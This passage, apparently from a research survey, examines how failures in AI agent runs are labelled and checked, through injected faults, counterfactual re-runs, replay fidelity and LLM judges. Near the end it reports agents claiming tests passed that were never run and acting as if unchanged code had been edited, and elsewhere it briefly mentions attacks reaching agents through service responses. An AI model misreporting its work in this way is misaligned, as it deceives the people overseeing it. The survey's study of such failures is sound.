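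Agents can also fail to notice contrary evidence that is in view. Another fault moved a trip's return date earlier, although the outbound flight in the same tool response contradicted the new date. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. When a fault changed the payment type, again with contrary evidence in the same response, they relied on the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

The results also show that "the agent recovered" can mean several things. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence about the reservation came late, the agent no longer stood by the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came early and the agent ignored it, the agent was still repeating the claim at the end. An agent that corrects itself may look better at the end of the log, but it has already misinformed the customer, and the correction does not undo anything else it did in the meantime.

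The table also shows how uneven a filtered dataset would be. GPT-5.6 Luna relied on the false report in one of its 29 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on it in all 30. If reliance led to failure, a dataset of these two models' failures would consist almost entirely of DeepSeek's runs, even though both models received the fault about equally often.

### How injected failures differ from natural ones

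*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) compares injected faults with real ones. Its benchmark asks agents to find the cause of faults in data pipelines, such as a wrong join between two tables. These faults are not the agents' own mistakes, but the comparison still tests whether performance on injected faults predicts performance on natural ones.

Each of the two comparisons used three models. The real incidents in the first comparison each came with a state from before the fix, which reproduced the problem, and a state from after the fix, which did not.

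| Model | Found the cause of injected faults | Found the cause of real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Second comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order on injected faults and real incidents in both comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence that injected faults can rank models correctly, since two random orderings of three models agree one time in six, and these models differ so much in ability that almost any sensible test would rank them this way. But the scores differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash found the cause of two in five injected faults and one in twenty real incidents, so anyone who relied on the injected faults to decide whether to use it would have greatly overestimated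 it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the real incidents, so they were not harder for every model.

A likely reason is that the injected and real faults were of different kinds. In the first comparison, the real incidents were almost all logic errors that produced wrong results without an error message. The injected faults were mostly structural, and some triggered explicit errors. Kwok and colleagues measured the difference between the two distributions of fault families as 1.0, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The second comparison is looser, because it used a wider range of injected faults and only about 40 incidents per model. The real incidents are also a selected group, since someone had to notice each problem and fix it in a way that others could reproduce.

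For agent trajectories, there is only indirect evidence about how realistic injected faults are. The language model in VERSE named the exact injected step 36.9% of the time. On 208 natural failures of coding agents with human labels, its first choice matched a human-marked step only 22.6% of the time, even though people could mark several steps per run. The natural failures came from different agents, and some of the human labels may be wrong, so the gap does not measure realism alone. The gap was larger for the trained model in *ReCast*, which put the labelled step first in 91.4% of the text trajectories from Who&When Pro, but in only 45.4% and 33.3% of the two parts of Who&When. It had trained on other trajectories from Who&When Pro, which helps, and injected labels may be more consistent than human ones. The injection may also leave textual cues that a model can learn.

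### What injection does well

The clearest advantage is scale. Aegis has about fifty times as many labelled failures as Who&When, enough to train a model as well as test one. There is some evidence that this training also helps with natural failures, as Kong and colleagues report that models trained on Aegis improved on Who&When. A small model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on their dataset outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by about 18%, although its training data also included natural failures. Labels can be less accurate for training than for testing, where each one is treated as the correct answer, because a model can still learn something useful when some labels are wrong.

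Injection also provides examples of rare faults. Ordinary logs may almost never include a guardrail letting a forbidden request through, but a developer needs to know whether a monitoring system would detect it. AgentChaosBench contains 25 such cases, as many as for any other fault. These artificial proportions don't matter for testing detection, but they don't show how common the faults are in practice.

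Knowing the fault also makes human labelling much easier. In SSCBench, three reviewers independently read 120 runs with a description of the false information and of what would refute it. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had relied on the false information (κ = 0.97). Where all three located the first step that relied on it, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 runs. In LongRCA Bench, where annotators had to find the error themselves in much longer logs, pairs chose the same step only 40% of the time. Injection alone doesn't show whether the agents used the false information or repaired it, but a reviewer who knows what was injected can check this quite reliably. SSCBench's automatic labels for reliance matched the reviewed ones in 111 of the 120 runs.

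## Labels tested by re-running the trajectory

When a failure occurs naturally, nobody knows in advance where the error is, but counterfactual replay can test a suspected step. In the payment run, a researcher who suspects step 3 restores the run to just before that step, corrects the total to 1,250 euros and lets the same agents continue. The researcher does this five times, then another five times with the original figure of 1,520 euros left in place. If the team pays the right amount in all five corrected runs and in none of the uncorrected ones, the misreading very probably mattered.

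### Why one successful re-run proves little

Suppose a failed run has ten suspected steps and only one is worth correcting. The agents succeed 90% of the time with that correction and 20% of the time with any of the other nine, which is the same rate as retrying from that point without a correction. Re-running each corrected step once gives, on average, 0.9 successes from the useful correction and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 from the useless ones, so two out of three successes are due to luck.

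Repeating the re-runs helps a lot. If the researcher re-runs each correction five times and accepts a step only after at least four successes, the useful correction passes 92% of the time and each useless one passes 0.7% of the time. About 94% of the accepted steps are then right. But if the agents would succeed 70% of the time with the original action, a useless correction would pass the same test 53% of the time. To find out which case applies, the researcher has to re-run the original action too.

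Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control in their scores. Their benchmark gives a language model a failed run and asks for one step and one replacement action. The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where small models handle refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. The software restores a run by executing every recorded action again and checking that each result matches the original exactly. The model that failed then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The score is the difference:

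causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Canale and Soulis had kept only stubborn failures, in which the model succeeded 3.5% of the time when it restarted from its first irreversible action. But when they restarted the same 62 runs at random steps with the original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of a lucky recovery evidently varies along a run, so a control at one step cannot replace a control at another. Subtracting the placebo success rate also changed the ranking of the 13 models that proposed corrections. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from fourth by raw success (53.2%) to ninth, though the differences between models were too small to establish any ranking.

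In one of the runs, a model had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed corrections at three different steps:

| Step changed | Replacement | Proposed by | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A different email | 9 models | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Looking up an order | 3 models | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
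| 42 | A larger refund | 1 model | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The larger refund made things worse, but without the placebo it would have seemed to have no effect. Five re-runs is still a small sample. If a replacement made no difference, a result at least as good as four successes against one would occur about one time in ten, and five against one about one time in forty.

Luan and colleagues measured how often a failure recurs when a run is repeated. The same failure returned in only 68% of executions when they restarted whole runs with the agents' temperature at 0, and in 81% when they replayed the recorded beginning and regenerated the rest. The improvement is modest, probably because the labelled steps came so early that replaying the beginning held little of each run fixed.

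### Searching for a correction that works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues re-ran trajectories to label the natural failures in *AgenTracer*, but without a placebo. They gave a language model the failed log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, the model proposed a small correction meant to fix the local error without revealing the whole solution, and the system re-ran from there. If the run failed again, the search moved to the next step. The first step whose correction led to success got the label.

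The published algorithm tries each correction once. If the useful correction is at the ninth step, the search first tries eight useless ones. At the 20% background rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least one of those eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. These chance successes bias the labels towards the start of the run.

The model's knowledge of the answer can shift them in the same direction. In the payment run, the model could rewrite the planner's first instruction to make the reader check the total digit by digit. If the reader then got the total right, the failure would be attributed to the planner at step 1, even though the planner had made no mistake.

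The prompt printed in the paper also does not match the algorithm. It has the model choose the mistaken step itself and suggest a fix, and it includes a place for information about previous diagnoses. If the software followed the prompt, it tested only the steps the model chose, so an earlier decisive step could have gone untested.

*DoVer* handles runs with several attempts by testing each attempt separately. It splits the log wherever the agents make a new plan, and a language model then proposes a faulty step for each attempt. The model also writes a matching edit to the coordinator's plan or to its instructions to another agent. The software loads a checkpoint, applies the edit and lets the agents continue, three times per edit. The verdict depends partly on whether the agents actually did what the edit asked. Across 234 edits to runs on web research tasks, the results were:

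| Verdict | Rule | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three runs succeed | 49 (21%) |
| Partially validated | Fewer succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the edit and get clearly further | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | Fewer succeed, and in at least two the agents follow the edit without getting clearly further | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | All other cases | 123 (53%) |

A language model judged whether the agents had followed the edit and how far they got. The experiment included no re-runs with the original message, and each failure came from a single run, so the agents may have been unlucky the first time. If they would succeed 20% of the time without the edit, about 10% of useless edits would still be followed by success in at least two of three runs. At that rate, luck could explain up to half of the validated cases.

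The results also do not test the expert labels in Who&When. Its published logs contain the agents' messages but not the state needed to resume a run, so *DoVer* reran the tasks and worked on the new failures.

A re-run that fails again refutes a diagnosis only for the edit that was tried. In one case, the edit told the web-browsing agent to open a file it had already opened. The agent did so, and the run failed again. This counts against the diagnosis, but a better instruction at the same step might have worked.

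Many of the results were inconclusive because of limits on what the agents could do. In one case, the edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, edits of the same type solved three previously inconclusive cases.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

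*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before a suspected one, has the same model decide that step again, and lets the run continue, so no one has to choose a correction. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome. If the new decisions mostly lead to success, the original decision was unlucky.

But redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. If the agents in the payment run redo step 2, where the reader only opens the invoice, the reader will also read the total again at step 3 and will usually get it right. Opening the invoice would then seem to have caused the failure. To avoid this, Shah labels the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, called the point of commitment. In the payment run, that is step 5 if the checker would usually catch the error on a second try and no later agent would.

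This rule is close to TraceElephant's point of no return and nearly the opposite of Who&When's choice of the earliest error. The label it gives also depends on the number of re-runs. A late step that rescues the run 5% of the time will not stand out in 20 re-runs but may in 1,000, which would move the label later.

Some failures require two mistakes. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure drops from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, far more than the total reduction of 0.91.

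To divide the total fairly, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. For each step, it calculates how much keeping the original action raises the chance of failure, and it averages this over the possible orders in which the steps could be fixed. If the first step is fixed while the second is still open, the chance rises from q² to q. If the second is already fixed, it rises from q to 1. The average is:

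½ (q − q²) + ½ (1 − q) = ½ (1 − q²) = 0.455

The second step gets the same share by symmetry. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the third, so the calculation works in this case, where the answer is known. Shah reports no test on natural failures, and the demonstrations use mock tools with no real side effects.

### Measuring the chance of success along a run

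*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* takes redrawing furthest and uses it to check labels. The researchers estimated V(h), the agent's chance of success from a given point in a run, by continuing the run from that point many times and measuring how often the agent succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 12 of 32 continuations from just before a step and in 2 of 32 from just after it, the step lowered its estimated chance of success from about 38% to 6%.

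The researchers had a coding agent attempt 150 software issues from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. The agent solved 77 issues every time and never solved 28. They took failed runs only from the 21 issues that it solved between two and six times, because the agent was able to solve these issues and there was a fair chance of finding where a failed run went wrong. Replay therefore provides little information about issues that are too hard for the agent.

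They rebuilt each run in a fresh copy of its software environment, compared the output and the changed files with the record after every step, and dropped the run if anything differed. For the 47 remaining runs, they made eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then added more around the largest falls. They also made at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each step that a language-model judge had labelled the first mistake.

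Four judges, all OpenAI models, produced 162 labels. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator with a software-engineering background separately labelled a smaller set of runs.

| Annotator | Labels measured | Success rate did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 30 (65%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 30 (65%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 26 (76%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 9 (75%) |
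| Human | 10 | 5 (50%) |

The success rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps (66%) labelled by the four judges. Only seven labels matched the decisive step, the one with the largest fall. The measurements for the human and Claude are less informative because the researchers planned the extra re-runs around the four judges' labels. Ten labels from one person are also far too few to show that people do better.

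The measurements are noisy. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 30% to 20% would look like no fall about a third of the time. If a step had no effect and the success rate was 30%, the estimates would still show a fall about four times in ten. The finding that large falls were rare is more reliable. The 162 labels referred to 95 different steps, and the success rate fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four of them. A second, weaker coding agent gave similar results, with no fall at 63% of 217 labels.

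The method is also imprecise about the decisive step. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so several steps could plausibly be labeled decisive. Estimates of the point after which success was very unlikely were more stable.

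The measurements did help in deciding when to restart a run. In 240 new runs restarted at points chosen from the measurements, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. The researchers estimate that restarting at the judges' labels would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, mostly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that would have succeeded without a restart.

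### Why success may not fall at a labelled step

One explanation is that the label is late. In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing between subfigures in a plotting library. It read the right part of the code at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the fix belonged elsewhere and ran a harmless search, after which none of 32 continuations succeeded. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the human chose step 20. The fourth judge chose step 49, a test run that passed. These labels mark later steps, where the error was easier to see but had already made success unlikely. Overall, 43 of the judges' 162 labels came after success had become very unlikely.

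The judges placed another 67 labels too early, before the largest fall, often on a step that looked like a mistake but did little harm. In runs with an explicit error message or failed test, only 3 of 138 labels were within one step of the first visible failure.

The label may also correctly answer a different question, because the judges were asked for the earliest wrong action given what the agent knew at the time, while V(h) measures how much a step changed this agent's chance of success. Once an agent has written down a wrong idea, it will nearly always act on it, so the wrong edit that follows hardly changes that chance. A reviewer could still reasonably label that edit, and a stronger agent might have reconsidered before making it. The second coding agent was measured on its own failures, so the study does not show how far the decisive step would move if a different agent continued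 from the same log.

A zero fall suggests that the labelled step did not make the failure more likely and is a poor place to restart this agent. The label could still be right as a judgment about the agent's work.

### What a restored run can miss

All these tests assume that the restored run is the same as the original up to the step in question. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) checked this in 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Each state was saved and restored several times, and a fixed script was run from it without a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the continuation of the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

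The saved states did not include the random number generator's position, so the tools failed at different moments. Saving that position made all 24 match. Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem. However, the final grade was the same in every case, so it is unknown how much such differences would affect a success-or-failure label.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for email, payments and music. They re-ran the recorded code and required the same printed output, database changes and test results. With the declared settings, 42 runs met these requirements. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did.

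Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. Comparing only the databases and test results shrank the gap between the two settings from 26 runs to four. Strict checks can therefore reject runs that match in most respects that matter. The rejected runs all had more than one login request. Of the 30 such runs, one passed under one setting and 27 under the other, while the other 41 runs passed under both. A dataset that keeps only the runs that replay exactly could lose nearly all failures of one kind.

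Passing the checks did not guarantee the same state either. For one run, both settings produced matching output, databases and test results, but one issued 20 different login tokens and the other issued the same token each time. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. The playlist request worked in one version and failed in the other. A correction that involved logging out could therefore seem to work or fail depending on how the researchers had restored the run.

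Trajectories on live websites are harder still to re-run, because a page may have changed since the original run. A re-run can then succeed because the answer is now easier to find. Luan and colleagues feed recorded responses back to the agents until the step they want to change, which keeps the earlier part of the log identical. But if an agent added an item to a shopping basket earlier, the replay returns the old confirmation without adding anything to the real basket. Their method therefore requires researchers to reset, isolate or restore any outside system that matters.

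Some actions cannot be repeated safely. Repeating the payment run with a real bank would send a supplier real money each time, so the researcher needs a simulated bank. The label's accuracy then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real bank.

### Whether causal claims should require a re-run

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Under the standard, anyone making such a claim should change that part of the history, continue the same agent from the same restored state, and report what happens. They should also report how closely restored runs match the original when nothing is changed. A less resource-intensive method, such as a model that reads logs, would be acceptable if its developers had validated it against such tests.

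Under the proposal, a researcher could replace a wrong action, repair errors in the text that the agent sees, attribute the same text to a different source, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. In the payment run, changing 1,520 to 1,250 in the conversation before step 4 would test whether the later agents fail because of the figure they received. The same edit after step 9 would create an impossible situation, because the agents would see the correct amount although the bank had already sent the wrong one.

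Their main argument is that someone reading a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. They illustrate a related problem with a collection of attacks on agents. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but about 85% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to these responses. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect in either direction.

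This is a good reason to distrust causal conclusions drawn from counts of labels. It is a weaker objection to labels that only describe a run, since an annotator doesn't need to re-run anything to establish that an agent repeated a step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither of their measurements applies the standard. Existing replay methods meet it only in part, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that none of those they reviewed, including *DoVer* and *Who&When Pro*, reports a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

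A re-run also tests only whether changing a step repairs the run, while many labels are meant to identify the original cause. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not be at that cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, a researcher can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Their results show only a loose connection between repairing a run and finding the cause. Causal repair averaged 48 points when a model chose the step that most other models had chosen, and 31 when it chose a different step. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved 45 points when it could choose the step freely, and still achieved 28 when it was forced to change the last step of every run.

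A repair can work even at a step that contains no mistake. In the payment run, the planner at step 4 only passes on the figure it received. If a researcher replaced that figure with 1,250, the team would probably pay the right amount, and the re-runs would support step 4 as well as steps 3, 5 and 9. Someone who only wants to rescue the run can use any of these steps. Canale and Soulis conclude that researchers also need attribution labels to find out why the agents failed, and they suggest combining both kinds of label on the same runs.

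## Labels assigned by language models

Many datasets get their failure labels from a language model that reads the log. Researchers can test such an LLM judge against gold labels from another source, or they can use its answers as the gold labels. The second use requires much stronger evidence that the judge is right, because its mistakes become part of the standard for scoring everything else.

Scores become circular when the model that assigns the labels is similar to the model being tested against them. Suppose a model labels the decisive step in 100 failed runs and gets 60 right. A second copy that makes the same mistakes would score 100% despite being wrong on 40 runs. A better method might be right on 80 runs, including the same 60, but it would lose points on the 20 runs where it found a step that the first model missed. Models from different companies are less alike than two copies,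 but they learn from much of the same text and may favour the same conspicuous steps.

*Failure as a Process* used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft labels, then tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell from the beginning of a run that the run could no longer recover. Sonnet's warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of such runs. People finalised every label, which limits the risk of bias from using two Claude models. If the models share a bias that the reviewers did not correct, the 82% is slightly too high.

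### MAST's annotator

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the 1,642 trajectories in the larger MAST dataset. The prompt contained the trajectory, the definitions of the failure modes and some human-labelled examples. They compared its answers with expert labels on trajectories that they had held out:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89% | 68% | 62% | 0.58 |
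| Definitions and examples | 94% | 83.3% | 77% | 0.77 |

Precision is the fraction of the model's yes answers that the experts also gave, and recall is the fraction of the experts' yes answers that the model also gave.

These figures also show roughly how common the failure modes were. Let π be the share of decisions in which the experts said yes. With examples in the prompt, the model missed 23% of these cases and found 77%. The ones it found were 83.3% of all its yes answers, so it said yes in 0.77π / 0.833 = 0.924π of decisions, and 0.154π were false alarms. Misses and false alarms together make up the 6% of answers that were wrong:

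0.23π + 0.154π = 0.06, so π ≈ 0.16

The figures for the prompt without examples also give about 0.16, and both calculations reproduce the published κ. The calculations assume that the scores pool all failure modes and trajectories, and the close match supports this assumption. An annotator who always answered "absent" would therefore have been right about 84% of the time, with a κ of 0.

At an error rate of 6% per label, a trajectory with 14 labels would have 0.84 wrong labels on average. If the mistakes were independent, only 42% of trajectories would have all 14 labels right.

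Counts over the whole dataset can be more accurate than the individual labels, because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. The model gave 92% as many yes answers as the experts. Counts of rare modes may be less accurate. The model gave a yes answer in about 3% of the decisions where the experts answered no. If that rate applied to a mode that occurs in one trajectory in a hundred, the dataset would contain nearly four false yes labels for every true one. The rate probably differs between modes, but the pooled scores don't show by how much.

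The test must also have been small, since the released human labels cover only 21 trajectories. Even if the test had used all 21, it would have included only 294 decisions, about 46 of them yes answers. The 95% confidence interval for recall would then run from about 62% to 86%.

According to a table in the paper, 1,432 of the 1,642 trajectories have only the model's labels. The agents in 400 of these ran on Qwen2.5-Coder or CodeLlama, and none of the groups of trajectories with human labels used those models. The 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama is much weaker than GPT-4o, so its agents may fail in ways that the experts never saw when they checked the annotator.

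### Agreement among models is weak evidence

For *ReCast*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and two agreed on another 346, so about 74% of the labels come from the vote alone. People reviewed the remaining 384. This focuses human effort on the runs where no two models agreed, but if two models make the same mistake, no reviewer checks the label.

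The votes do not show how common shared mistakes are. If each model had the same chance of being right on every run and their mistakes were independent, each would have to be right about 80% of the time for the votes to be unanimous on 51% of runs, and only about 10% of runs would lack a majority. In fact, 26% did. This could be because some runs were much easier than others or because the models shared mistakes.

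Assuming every run had three valid answers, two models chose the same step about 59% of the time. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench agreed less often, 40% of the time, but their runs were much longer. *ReCast* tested three other models on runs from the same two agent systems, giving them a whole log at once, and they matched human labels only 3% to 27% of the time. Those models were probably weaker than the three that voted, and the human labels are disputed, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. It still suggests that the 59% overstates how often the voting models would match an expert.

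The voted labels contain useful information. After training on them, *ReCast*'s model ranked the human-labelled step first more often than any of the judges in the comparison did. Testing on human labels is also safer than testing on the voted labels, because the score then depends on people's judgment.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison with experts. It describes AdaMAST, a program that derives a list of failure types from a system's own logs. Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) used such a list to label 117 of TRAIL's trajectories. The models had to cite evidence for each label, and they discussed their answers once before voting. The researchers translated the results into TRAIL's 20 categories and into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors.

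| Comparison | κ on three broad areas | κ on 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's vote and experts | 0.725 | About 0.34 |
| Each model and experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| Pairs of models | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

On the 20 categories, the models agreed with one another about twice as well as they agreed with the experts. Part of this difference comes from the discussion, because each model had seen the others' answers. TRAIL's labels also have known problems, and translating from one list to another probably also lowered agreement with the experts. Even so, someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the fine categories were fairly reliable, which the experts' labels do not support.

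The number of votes required also made a large difference. In a version without discussion or required evidence, κ with the experts was 0.68 when one model's vote was enough, 0.50 when two were needed and 0.31 when three were. A stricter rule removes false alarms, but here it evidently also removed many real errors that only one or two models had noticed. With four copies of GPT-5.4, κ fell only from 0.63 with one vote to 0.56 with three. The copies probably gave much the same answers, so three matching votes from them are little more reliable than one.

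AdaMAST also uses agreement to decide when a list of failure types is ready. Four models label five trajectories at a time, and the program accepts the list once κ on the broad areas reaches 0.75. If κ is lower, the program merges, adds or renames types and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the list is used consistently but not that it is correct. Merging two types that the models confuse will raise agreement even when a developer would need to fix them differently.

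### Having people check a model's labels

In *Failure as a Process*, two people checked Claude's draft for each run and agreed closely, with a κ of 0.83 for the nine types of root cause and a weighted κ of at least 0.94 for the three points in time. Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not comparable with the rates of exact agreement reported for other datasets.

Showing two annotators the same draft label can raise their agreement considerably without making the labels more accurate. Suppose that two annotators working alone would choose the same step in 60% of runs, and that each would match the draft in 60% of runs. If each independently keeps the draft in a random 80% of runs, both keep it in 64% of runs and therefore agree on all of those. In the other 36%, they still agree 60% of the time. Their overall agreement is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.6, or about 86%.

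Nobody knows how often these annotators kept a draft label they would not have chosen themselves. Researchers could find out by giving some annotators no draft, or by putting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the annotators correct.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, asked people to assess the model's answers instead of finalising them. Three judges examined every step taken by agents in customer-service and data-analysis tasks and explained each error they flagged. Experienced data scientists then decided whether each flag was in the right place and whether the explanation was sound. On 15 trajectories that three annotators assessed independently, agreement was fairly high (α = 0.78). The totals by judge are:

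| Judge | Flags | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for locating an error and 65% for giving the reason. By either set of figures, judges were clearly better at finding an error than at explaining it. With more reasoning, the same model's false flags fell from 41% to 16%. Some false flags may be due to missing information, because the judges saw only the run up to the step in question while the annotators saw all of it.

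*Counsel* measures precision but not recall, because people assessed only flagged steps. However, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort correctly located 362 errors, so the runs contained at least that many. Qwen3-235B correctly located 216, so its recall was at most 60%, although it had the lowest rate of false flags. A dataset built from Qwen3-235B's labels would have relatively few false labels but omit many errors.

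In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) also had people look for errors the model had missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for "implicit failures", meaning local errors that do not determine the outcome on their own. Two members of the research team audited 45 of these runs. Both reviewed 73 of Gemini's labels and both kept 64 (88%), and they never both rejected the same label. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, but only five of these appeared on both reviewers' lists.

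Such a small overlap suggests that the reviewers missed errors too. Ecologists use the overlap between two counts to estimate the size of an animal population, including animals that neither count included. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and c are on both lists, the estimated total is ab/c. The two lists here add up to 26 errors, with 5 on both, so if each reviewer found 13, Gemini missed an estimated 34 errors (13 × 13 / 5). It would then have found 64 of 98 errors (65%). If only the five errors that both reviewers found were real, it would have found 64 of 69 (93%). Its true recall could be anywhere in this range, so counts of implicit failures may be too low.

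Huang and colleagues also had GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro label 90 of the runs. Gemini found 157 (90%) of the 174 errors that at least three of the four models flagged, but its own labels helped to select those errors. It found 81 (83%) of the 98 errors that the other three models all flagged, which is a fairer measure because Gemini's labels were not used to select them.

Replaying runs gives a reason to doubt another part of these labels. The researchers restored failed runs to the step labelled as the error, then continued them with either the original step or a correction written by Gemini. In four of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, the correction raised the success rate of these runs by 23 to 46 percentage points compared with the original step. For MetaGPT agents answering multiple-choice questions, the rate rose from 1% to 47%. The correction showed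 no clear benefit in the other three combinations.

Huang and colleagues conclude that these errors are promising places to intervene. However, the model had judged from the log alone that the errors did not determine the outcome, and that judgment is doubtful if correcting an error turns a failure into a success. For many failed runs, the replays do not support the model's judgment. The corrections may also have helped the agents in ways other than fixing the error, which can easily happen when a question has only a few possible answers.

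### How well judges find the decisive step in late 2026

In 2025, the best method in the original Who&When study identified the right step in 14.2% of runs. The best model on TRAIL scored 11% at identifying both the location and the category of errors. Newer models do better, but not well enough to replace experts.

*ReCast* tested Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with two prompts from Who&When. One gives the model the whole log at once. The other has it go through the log in order and decide at each step whether the decisive error has occurred. The table shows the range across the three models.

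| Failed runs | Source of the labels | Whole log | Step by step | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | People | 22–27% | 30–32% | 16% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | People | 3–18% | 17–21% | 6% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | People | 7–15% | 24–29% | 13% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | People | 4–10% | 11–19% | 6% |
| AFTraj-2K | Injected faults and models | 19–30% | 52–54% | 11% |
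| Who&When Pro, text | Injected faults | 21–33% | 60–64% | 26% |

With the better prompt, the judges matched between 11% and 32% of the human labels on natural failures. They did about twice as well or better on Who&When Pro. Its runs average only six steps and, as with other datasets, cues in the text may help a judge that has not understood the failure. The score on AFTraj-2K may partly measure how well one model matches others, because language models proposed and verified the labels for its natural failures.

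Judging step by step helped more than switching between these three models. This approach may suit datasets that label the earliest decisive error, because the judge can pick an early step before later symptoms mislead it. A more elaborate method, CHIEF, first builds a graph of how the steps in a run depend on one another. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, CHIEF raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, and from 21% to 24% on Magentic-One.

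None of the three models in the table was the strongest available in late 2026, so the best judges may well score higher. But in the re-runs of coding agents, most of the steps that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled did not lower the agent's measured chance of success. If a dataset took its decisive steps from any one of the three models, its labels would differ from the experts' in at least two thirds of natural failures.

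### Which labels models assign dependably

Models label errors most reliably when the evidence is explicit and close to the error. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of four models, agreement was strongest on malformed tool arguments, unsupported claims, failed actions followed by a visible repair, and incomplete work flagged by a coordinating agent. Agreement does not prove the labels right, but a reader can check most of them against a few lines of the log.

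Finding the errors that Gemini missed often required connecting distant parts of a run or noticing that something was absent. For example, one agent reported that software tests had passed when it had never run them, and another continued as if it had changed the code when the files were unchanged. In the payment run, a model would easily label a transfer that the bank rejected, but it would be harder for it to notice that the checker approved the total without opening the invoice, because no step in the log records the omission.

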